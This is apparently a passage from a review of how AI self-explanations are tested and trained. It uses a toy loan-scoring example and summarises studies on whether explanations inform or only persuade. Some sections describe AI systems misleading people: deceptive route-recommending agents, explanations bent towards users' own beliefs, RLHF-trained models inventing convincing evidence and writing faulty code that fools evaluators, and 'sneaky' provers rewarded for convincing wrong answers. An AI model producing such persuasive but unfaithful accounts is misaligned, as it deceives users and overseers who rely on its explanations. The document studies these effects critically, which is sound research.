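This study's five predictors also illustrate the calculation for novices and experts. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, so the weaker predictor gained more than twice as many points. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement gives normalized gains of 0.34 and 0.23, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it.

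Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar difference between readers. They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Two other language models, acting as judges, then predicted the models' answers to related questions. The table gives the average unnormalized increase in accuracy.

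| Judge | With a chain of thought | With a post-hoc rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| Stronger (GPT-4.1) | 0.149 | 0.156 |

The weaker judge gained about twice as much as the stronger one, but the type of explanation made little difference. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had also found no clear difference between the two types. An explanation can evidently help people predict a model even if the model wrote it after giving its answer.

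Mayne and colleagues found higher gains for the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users than for the models' chains of thought. The chains of thought were more than five times as long on average, which may have made the important reasons harder to find. Mayne and colleagues' prompt asked the models to list the most important factors, whereas in Young's experiment the text for users often left out the hint that had changed the answer. A short explanation written for a reader can therefore be a better guide to the model than its longer chain of thought, at least when the model is asked to name the factors that mattered.

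The judges' gains in Hong and Roth's study look larger than they are because judges could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. On one set of questions about GPT-4, the weaker judge attempted 57% without a chain of thought and 91% with one. Its overall accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807, mostly because it guessed more often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 0.843 to 0.882.

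The 28 human participants had to choose yes or no every time. GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634, a normalized gain of only about 0.05. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

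### When a language model does the predicting

The largest study used only language models as predictors, so its gains of 11% to 37% may not apply to people. Evidence on whether models can replace people as predictors is mixed. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions matched people's about as well as people's predictions matched one another's. In Hong and Roth's study, the judges' predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time.

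A language model may also be able to predict the outputs from its own knowledge of the subject, with little help from the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always named the correct category would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 without an explanation, when they were given only the text and the category names, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

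Adding explanations changed the audience's predictions very little. To explain the category "dentist", one method produced the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", and another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped most with the harder task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

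Testers can try to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which category each label stands for, as the highest-scoring ones did in Poché and colleagues' study. If the lender renamed its verdicts A, B and C, the note "A means refusal" would greatly improve predictions without revealing anything about the formula. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a note for comparison, using several predictors, and choosing tasks that the predictors can't easily solve from what they already know.

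The formula for the gain offers some protection, because a predictor that ignores the explanation has a gain of about zero, however well it knows the subject. But a gain near zero could mean that the explanation is bad or that the predictor didn't use it. Poché and colleagues tested only models that had up to 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger predictors may make better use of explanations.

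### Which questions the testers choose

The lender's better letter explained the effects of Ana's missed payment and her income but left out how long she had lived at her address. She might assume that how long she has lived there makes no difference.

| Change to Ana's application | Her prediction | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | Review | 46, review |
| Income of 54 thousand | Approval | 50, approval |
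| No missed payment and an income of 44 thousand | Approval | 50, approval |
| 5 years at her address | Refusal | 40, review |
| 10 years at her address | Refusal | 50, approval |
| No missed payment and 5 years at her address | Review | 50, approval |

She answers the first three questions correctly and the last three incorrectly, so the testers could make the same letter look perfect or worthless by choosing which questions to ask.

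Hong and Roth found that the effect of explanations varied with how the new questions were made. They changed questions in several ways based on Grice's maxims, for example by turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", and also had language models write new ones. Explanations raised human accuracy by 6 percentage points when the new question included extra background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the question. The study had few participants, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

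The gain also depends on how much the new question differs from the one explained. In a separate test of one model, Mayne and colleagues found that the gain fell as they allowed more features to change. Distant questions can also require knowledge that the explanation wasn't meant to provide. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader would have to know what weight the model would give for the bill.

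Chen, Zhong and colleagues think a model's users and developers should decide which related questions matter to them. Ana would ask about realistic changes to her application, and about changes that might reveal a reason she doesn't suspect. An auditor might instead change only the applicant's sex.

### What readers bring to the test

People fill the gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. If a model generates the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, most readers will predict that it will answer that pigs can use them, because they know that pigs are omnivores. But the model might lack this information, and it could then answer that pigs can't, without contradicting its explanation.

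Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, examine the role of such knowledge, which they call task-specific intuitions. They distinguish between knowing what the model will output, knowing the right answer, and knowing when the model is wrong. They prove that an explanation derived only from the model can help people with no intuitions about a task predict the model's output. But once these people have seen the output, the explanation can't help them work out the right answer or tell whether the model is wrong.

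Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols to sport, but can't tell whether the link makes sense. Ana is in a similar position if she learns that a missed payment deducts 10 points but doesn't know how well missed payments predict whether people repay their loans. She could predict every verdict correctly and still not know whether the formula is any good. An experienced loan officer might see from the same explanation that the penalty is too high.

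The paper also describes an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, based on the person's age and education. Participants saw a prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. The researchers had made up both the prediction and the explanation so that they could control whether the explanation matched people's intuitions. Participants agreed with the prediction 54.32% of the time when they could see the feature names, and 70.64% of the time when the researchers replaced the names with A and B, which left participants without intuitions to rely on.

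Among participants who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income, agreement with the model's predictions was 90.71% when the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the difference came from the explanation. This experiment measured whether people accepted an output, not whether they could predict one, and it didn't directly test the proofs. But it shows why testers need to ask participants what the model will do rather than what is true. Hong and Roth told their participants to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

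Readers' intuitions also affect how much an explanation can improve their predictions. Readers who already assume that missed payments count against an applicant will predict many verdicts correctly without a letter, so they have less room to improve. The letter can help more where their assumptions are wrong, for example if they think the lender considers debts. Testers should therefore record what each audience expects before it reads the letter, and include questions where those expectations differ from the model's verdicts.

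### Correct predictions from the wrong mechanism

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's steps. The toy lender's false story about a required income leads to the right verdict for every applicant, so readers who can do the arithmetic would reach a normalized gain of 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would also let readers predict its answer, because the school method it describes gives the right total.

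*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this objection because it uses a behavioural standard of faithfulness. Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's internal decision process.

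## Testing whether the explanation informs or only persuades

To measure how well readers can predict a model, testers have to invent new questions and run the model on each one. Asking people whether they trust an explanation or found it helpful takes much less work, but a high rating doesn't show that they learned anything about the model.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman uses "persuasive" more broadly than most people do, so a persuasive explanation needn't be dishonest. For example, if a researcher builds a decision tree (a flow chart of simple questions) 40 levels deep and then cuts off everything below the tenth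 level, Herman counts the cut as persuasive.

Ratings are not a reliable way to distinguish explanations that inform from those that only persuade, because people tend to trust explanations that match what they expect. Herman warns that when users have a faulty picture of a model, they will at some point rate explanations more highly for resembling that picture. Suppose Ana believes that income decides nearly everything. She would probably rate a letter that cites her income as clearer and more trustworthy than one that cites her missed payment. A high rating could mean that she now understands the formula or that the letter repeated her own opinion.

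Herman adds that the problem can grow over time, because researchers publish the methods that score well with users and others copy them. A whole field can then drift towards flattering its users without anyone intending it. Herman did not test this argument experimentally, but later experiments support much of it.

People can also underrate a good explanation. *New UMUAI Paper* (CG3HCI research group, 2025) describes an experiment in which 288 people used an AI system for loan approvals. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them.

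### Right answers and wrong answers

A better test gives people a task that they can't do well just by believing the explanation. Suppose the lender asks its clerks to check 20 verdicts against the applicants' documents. In 10 of the applications, a mistyped entry has led the program to return the wrong verdict. The lender tries two versions of its letter.

| What the clerks see | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
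|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| Verdict and letter A | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Verdict and letter B | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 + 7 = 15 |

Letter A makes the clerks more willing to accept any verdict, while letter B helps them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. If the lender had tested the letters only on right verdicts, letter A would have looked better.

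*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed why earlier studies had made explanations look more useful than they were. In one of those studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done even better by accepting all its answers. An explanation that only made them trust the AI more would therefore have raised their accuracy.

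Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. The 1,626 participants judged reviews of beer and books or answered questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the AI's answer and its confidence. As with letter A, explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

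The type of explanation may also affect how often people accept wrong recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study of lending decisions with 121 people. Participants who saw no explanation accepted 62.0% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.5% for those who saw one based on the application's features and 70.9% for those who saw one based on predicted outcomes. Participants varied widely within each group, so the difference is only suggestive.

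Longer explanations may also be more persuasive. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada et al., 2026), 124 people classified news articles as left, center or right, then saw GPT-4's classification with a brief or detailed explanation. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's. The odds that participants would change their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a publisher's leaning is only a rough guide to a single article. But the rise in confidence in both cases gives little reason to think that participants were learning when to rely on GPT-4.

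### Giving people their own reasons back

Unlike these studies, *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) deliberately made explanations less faithful, by controlled amounts, to suit their readers. The 167 participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each person gave to each criterion. Then, for each of 50 cases, participants made a decision, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, and decided again.

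The AI's predictions were always the original ones. Only the explanations changed, according to the formula

stated weights = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × model's weights

The explanation gives the model's own criteria when α is 0 and the user's criteria, presented as the AI's, when α is 1. The researchers used five values of α in random order, with ten cases for each, and didn't tell participants about the changes until afterwards.

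The same formula can produce an explanation of why the lender refused Ana and approved Ben. Of the 14 points between their scores, income accounts for 2, years at their address for 2 and the missed payment for 10, so the model's weights are 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. Suppose Ana's own weights are 0.8 for income and 0.1 for each of the others. The table shows the blended weights and the scores she would predict if she used them to divide up the 14 points.

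| α | Income | Years | Missed payment | Predicted score with Ben's income | Predicted score with no missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 71% | 38, refusal | 46, review |
| 0.25 | 31% | 13% | 56% | 40.3, review | 43.9, review |
| 0.5 | 47% | 12% | 41% | 42.6, review | 41.7, review |
| 0.75 | 64% | 11% | 25% | 44.9, review | 39.6, refusal |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 47.2, review | 37.4, refusal |

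Income becomes the leading reason when

0.8α + (1 − α)/7 = 0.1α + 5(1 − α)/7

which gives α = 4/8.9, or about 0.45. Beyond that point, the lender would be telling Ana that her income was the main difference between her and Ben. Yet with Ben's income she would score 42 + 6 − 10 = 38, and the lender would still refuse her.

The explanation misleads her even before its leading reason changes. At α = 0.25, the missed payment still comes first, as it should, but she would wrongly expect Ben's income to get her a review. Checking only the order of the letter's reasons would miss this error.

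Every blend also names only factors that the model uses, so blending is harder to notice than citing a factor that isn't in the formula, such as Ana's short time in her job. Ana would see three entries from her own form, in proportions that seem sensible to her.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of blending on three tasks, with different results:

- **Income.** Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher.
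- **Dating.** Participants predicted whether someone would want to date a person again. Agreement also rose significantly at 0.75 and above, and the researchers report an increase even at 0.25.
- **Reoffending.** Participants predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Agreement didn't change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose, most notably when α was 0.75 or higher.

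In the income and dating tasks, participants followed the AI more often because its explanation had become less accurate about the AI. In the reoffending task, people gave higher ratings to explanations that described the system less accurately, which shows the danger of relying on ratings, although the ratings had no detectable effect on their decisions. Yang and colleagues also found that matching explanations to people's own criteria made participants more alike in how easily the AI swayed them, so differences between individuals offered less protection.

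After learning what the researchers had done, 71.8% of participants objected to adjusting explanations in the reoffending task, but they were more accepting of it in the dating task. For reoffending, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory. Participants generally expected disclosure in the other tasks too, even where they found the adjustment acceptable. A company therefore can't assume that users who accept tailored explanations also accept not being told about the tailoring.

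If an AI is usually right, people who agree with it more often will make better decisions. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, review their own trials of a system built on this idea. The system predicts how showing or emphasizing an explanation will influence a user, then chooses explanations that should lead the user to the decision the AI suggests. They present this as guidance without coercion and discuss its benefits and challenges.

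The approach might suit a navigation app whose user only wants to arrive on time. It doesn't suit the lender well, because Ana needs the explanation partly to find out whether the decision was wrong. A system that emphasizes whatever makes her accept the decision will do so even when someone has entered a missed payment by mistake.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can write a persuasive argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people judge a model's answers when they can't easily work them out themselves. The participants were high school graduates, who judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam.

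The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- the model's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought);
- a summary of that trace by another model, similar to what many commercial products show;
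- a post-hoc rationale that argued only for the answer;
- arguments both for and against the answer.

Participants could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment, so accepting everything would have cost them half of their bonus.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is also useful for comparing explanations, and we can calculate it from the published percentages. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, and 47.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. For every 100 answers, they therefore accepted 0.573 × 47.3 = 27.1 wrong ones. Since 50 of the 100 were wrong, they accepted 27.1/50, or 54%, of the wrong answers. The same calculation works for the other groups.

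| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 6 | |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 64% |
| One-sided rationale | 74% | 58% | 16 | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 72% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations led people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Consistent with this, people who read the one-sided rationale accepted more of both. Palod and colleagues also conclude that only the arguments for and against really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Those arguments also reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most.

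The reasoning trace was an exception, because people who saw it accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Even on the paper's own measure of false trust, every type of explanation did better than the answer alone, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

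These differences may not be reliable either. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if those judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 7 points. The gap between showing the answer alone and showing arguments for and against it is no larger than that, so a repeat of the study could easily put the conditions in a different order.

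The helpfulness ratings differed much more. Participants rated whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The one-sided rationale received the most positive responses (83.0%), and the trace received the fewest (56.5%). But the rationale came from DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answer. V3 was given DeepSeek R1's answer and told to explain why it was correct. R1 wrote the trace itself before answering, though the trace might not have been faithful.

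Finding an explanation helpful could also make people less careful. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they rated the reasoning trace as helpful, compared with 35.6% when they rated it as unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly with the helpful traces (55.8% versus 66.7%). A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong.

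The results also varied with what participants already knew. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. Few participants said they knew any answer immediately, so the second comparison is weak. Together, the results suggest that arguments on both sides can help an unsure reader but distract one who could have checked the answer unaided.

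Arguments on both sides may help people judge an answer without describing how the model produced it. In the paper's sample problem, DeepSeek R1 solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, that R1 hadn't made. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in a pilot study with 50 people in each group. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw highlighted words supporting both possible ratings of a beer review than when they saw only those supporting the AI's answer. But they were more accurate overall with the one-sided version.

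The lender can take both sides directly from the formula. A letter listing what raised Ana's score and what lowered it gives her something to check on each side, and all of it is true of the model. A general list of reasons lenders sometimes make mistakes might make her more cautious, but it would contain nothing about her own refusal.

### Fitting an argument to someone's life

An explainer can also connect the evidence to the listener's circumstances without changing it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested how strongly this influences people. They asked 240 investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system and then rank them again. The stocks were similar enough that any ranking was defensible.

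The researchers decided in advance which order the AI would argue for, independently of the participant's own ranking. The AI followed the same six-step argument in every conversation and could use only figures and arguments that participants had in front of them. The researchers varied whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality and whether it linked its arguments to their age, job, income, household, location and values. Half of the participants got each kind of tailoring. In the second kind, for example, the AI might tell someone that they would rather own something lasting than make a quick profit.

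The share of participants who changed their ranking was 35.0% without the personal arguments and 59.2% with them. The personal arguments also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's order. Matching the tone had a smaller effect, raising the share who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%, and this effect was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

The researchers did not detect a difference between people who heard personal arguments and those who didn't in how they rated the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability, correctness or quality of answers. People who heard personal arguments did feel more influenced, with an average rating of 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46, but they still changed their rankings.

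Participants who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ordering, even though they tended to rate its advice as less correct. People with less investment experience felt more influenced and seemed to move further, but the differences in their decisions weren't significant after correction.

Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each stock, but personal arguments had no detectable effect on those ratings. Even with neither kind of personalization, 26.7% of participants changed their ranking, so the AI's structured argument was already persuasive. The stocks had no correct order, so changing a ranking wasn't necessarily a mistake.

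This experiment tested advice about stocks, not explanations of a model's output. The researchers assigned the order, which the AI presented as its own judgment, and participants didn't have to work out where it came from. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether personal details make an account of a model less accurate. It does show that they can change decisions even when the evidence stays the same and ratings barely change.

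Personal details in a letter about a model carry an extra risk, because the reader may assume the model used them. Suppose the lender writes, "As a nurse with a steady job, you will understand that a missed payment stands out." The description of Ana may well be accurate, and the missed payment did lower her score. But she could easily conclude that the model had used her job, which isn't in the formula.

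### What people like and what helps them

Someone who wants to mislead people can follow much of the standard advice on good explanations. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Explainable AI*. They asked 50 people to choose from several routes on a map with marked travel times. Participants then saw an AI agent's recommendation and could change their choice. The recommended route was typically longer, as if a shop owner had paid to send traffic past the shop.

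The researchers based their deceptive agents on findings about what people want from explanations, many of them from Miller's survey. They describe four:

- The exhaustive agent talked at length about matters such as topography and traffic signals. Everything it told people was true, but none of it helped them choose.
- The contrastive agent compared its route only with slower ones.
- The statistical agent gave general formulas relating distance, speed and time.
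- The sociable agent flattered people by praising their taste.

The exhaustive and contrastive agents each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the statistical agent and 18% for the sociable one. Forty-four of the 50 participants changed their route at least once.

At the end, participants could choose an agent to install in their car. The exhaustive agent (40%) and the contrastive agent (38%) were the most popular, even though they had misled people most often. Only 12% wanted no agent.

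The lender would be using the contrastive agent's method if it compared Ana with Cora instead of Ben to avoid discussing missed payments. Masters and colleagues recommend letting people make their own comparisons, giving only relevant information, avoiding humanlike features and making the full data available on request.

They tested this advice with another agent, which also recommended a bad route but gave no explicit explanation. It listed the routes in a plain table ranked by speed, and changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. This agent differed from the others in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But people could see from the table that the recommended route was slower, and the agent had no way to persuade them otherwise.

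Even honest tailoring can go wrong if it follows people's preferences too closely. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognize these from a flaw in the explanation, such as an irrelevant mention of the weather.

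In the main experiment, which had 60 participants, a system chose the format for each person. One version used only people's feedback about which formats they liked. Another balanced this against how well they had done with each format:

chance of each format = λ × preference + (1 − λ) × performance

Here, "preference" and "performance" are the probabilities that the system would choose each format if it considered only preference or only performance. The system predicted which way the person would turn, then raised λ if it expected them to choose correctly and lowered it if it expected a mistake, so that preferences counted most when little was at stake.

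During the drive, people gave more positive feedback to the version that followed their preferences, but with it they also accepted more wrong suggestions and took longer routes. Looking back, they no longer seemed to prefer it. A company that relies on a thumbs-up after each explanation could therefore choose a version that leaves its users worse off and that they wouldn't favour on reflection.

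The balanced version did no better than giving everyone sentences, which an earlier experiment had found to be the best format overall. But with the balanced version, designers wouldn't need to know the best format in advance. The study tested whether people could use explanations to catch errors, and for that purpose, tailoring the format to what people could use worked better than tailoring it to what they liked. It didn't test whether explanations matched a real model's computation, because the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand.

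### Setting up the test

The lender's own test needs enough wrong verdicts to show how the clerks respond to them. The lender should report results for right and wrong verdicts separately, because overall accuracy can be higher with the worse letter. Suppose that 95% of the program's verdicts are right in everyday use, and that the clerks behave as they did in the 20-verdict trial.

| | Correct decisions overall | Errors caught |
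|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87% | 30% |
| Letter B | 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 79.5% | 70% |

The lender employs clerks to catch errors, and they would catch more than twice as many with letter B. Letter A now looks better because it makes them more likely to accept verdicts that are nearly always right, but the lender could drop the check and be right 95% of the time.

As in tests of prediction, the trial needs a group that sees the verdict without a letter. It also helps to give another group a deliberately unfaithful letter, such as the blend with α = 1. If readers trust that letter as much as the accurate one, their trust is no evidence that a letter is faithful. But they should be worse at using it to predict how changes to an application would affect the verdict. If they aren't, the questions are probably too easy. The lender should tell participants about the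 false letter afterwards and shouldn't try it on real applicants.

Catching errors and predicting the model are different skills, so the lender needs to test both. A clerk may know what the program will do with a missed payment but not notice that someone entered one by mistake, while another who checks every document may catch the mistake without understanding the formula. Letters that argue both sides of a case, drawing only on the formula, should help with both tasks, but the lender would have to test this with each audience. The results from the exam problems suggest that the extra arguments might distract experienced clerks.

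Herman's main proposal would make it easier to see what tailoring had changed. Developers would first produce the most accurate explanation they could in an understandable format and measure how well it matched the model, which doesn't require human ratings. They would then adapt it to the user. For Ana, the first version could be the formula with her three entries filled in, and the second could be her letter. An auditor who had both could see whether the letter had only left out arithmetic or had understated the effect of her missed payment and overstated that of her income.

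Ana should also be able to see the first version. Telling her that someone has adapted the letter for her would fit what Yang and colleagues' participants wanted, but it might not protect her. The investors in the stock experiment changed their rankings even though they noticed the AI's influence. With the original figures, she could check that Ben's income would have left her at 38.

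## Training a model to explain itself clearly and faithfully

A developer can use a test of explanations to train a model as well as to judge it. Training on the test's scores makes the model more likely to write high-scoring texts, including ones that score well for reasons the developer never intended. For each kind of training, we therefore need to know what other texts would score as well as a clear and accurate explanation.

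### Learning from written reasoning

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, used very small models to study how this can produce written reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Each training example consisted of a problem, one line of working and an answer:

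2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers start again from 0 after 96, so −1 becomes 96. In some examples, the researchers replaced a number in the problem or the working with a random one but kept the correct answer. After training, they changed the working and checked whether the model's answer changed.

When the working contained few errors, the models used it to calculate the answer. Above a certain error rate, they ignored it and calculated the answer directly from the problem. One model, trained with errors in 1% of the problems and 10% of the working, first relied on the working. As training continued, its answers became uncertain whenever the working and the problem disagreed, and it finally skipped the working, so longer training made its reasoning less faithful. When the problems were harder to solve in one step, models kept using the working at higher error rates.

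Suppose the lender trains a model on old files in which clerks often mistyped the line "40 + 6 = 46" but recorded the right verdict. The model could learn to write that line without using it to reach its verdict, even though nobody rewarded it for misleading anyone. We can't tell from the experiment how often this happens in large models, which learn from far more varied text and are then trained further in other ways.

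In instruction tuning, developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. If this makes the model's explanations longer, they may mention more of the factors that influenced its answers, but also more factors that didn't. Suppose testers add a detail to each of 100 applications, and it changes the model's verdict in 50 of them. They can then calculate the correlation between whether the detail changed the verdict and whether the explanation mentioned it.

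| Explanations | Mentioned when it mattered | Mentioned when it didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.35 |
| Long | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.35 |
| More faithful | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.70 |

The long explanations reveal more than twice as many real influences as the short ones, but they are no better at separating real influences from irrelevant details. A model that switched from short explanations to long ones would omit fewer real influences but include more irrelevant details.

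*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) analysed this tradeoff in 75 models from 13 families. It used a correlation like the one in the table and a measure that accounts for how well a model explains itself at different levels of detail. Larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure, which suggests that they weren't just mentioning more. An improvement after instruction tuning would have to pass the same check before we could call it more than a change in length. The effect of size is disputed, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that it no longer held once models were moderately capable.

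### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the first model learns to write responses that the second one scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes the model's errors harder for people to spot.

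Their models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote computer programs. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because that resembled how people checked programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

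| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs became barely more correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

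A later attempt to reproduce part of this study undermined it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. They reran only the setting with the general reward, using the full stories and a newer model, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating.

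Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two settings. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment probably exaggerated how strongly models respond to that incentive in ordinary RLHF. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also have limited information.

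The flawed experiment may be more realistic than the corrected one when the thing being explained is a model. A reward model that hasn't read the story can only reward an argument for sounding right. Someone rating a language model's account of its own reasons is in much the same position, because they can't see the model's computation. Showing a rater Ana's whole application would help them judge whether the verdict was right, but not whether the stated reason had produced it.

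Another possible reward is the listener's success at a task. The essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* proposes training an explainer to help a listener guess the right answer. If x is the input, y the right answer and e the explanation, then

P(y | x, e) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)

If an explanation is equally likely whatever the right answer is, the fraction is 1 and the listener learns nothing from the explanation. This reward would discourage empty reassurance, but it would also reward information about the world, whether or not the model uses it. If the listener has to guess whether Ana will repay a loan, her car loan could be the most useful thing to mention, even though the lender's formula ignores it.

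### Rewarding text that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They started with a model from the GPT-4 family and rewarded it only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and made more mistakes.

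The researchers then set up a game between this kind of model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from provers trained in earlier rounds.
2. The researchers give the prover a problem and tell it to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. A helpful prover earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. A sneaky prover earns one for an incorrect solution that convinces it.
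4. The new solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round, and both models start again from their original state.

In the version that worked best, the reward was

reward = verifier's score × (1 if the solution fits the role, −1 if it doesn't)

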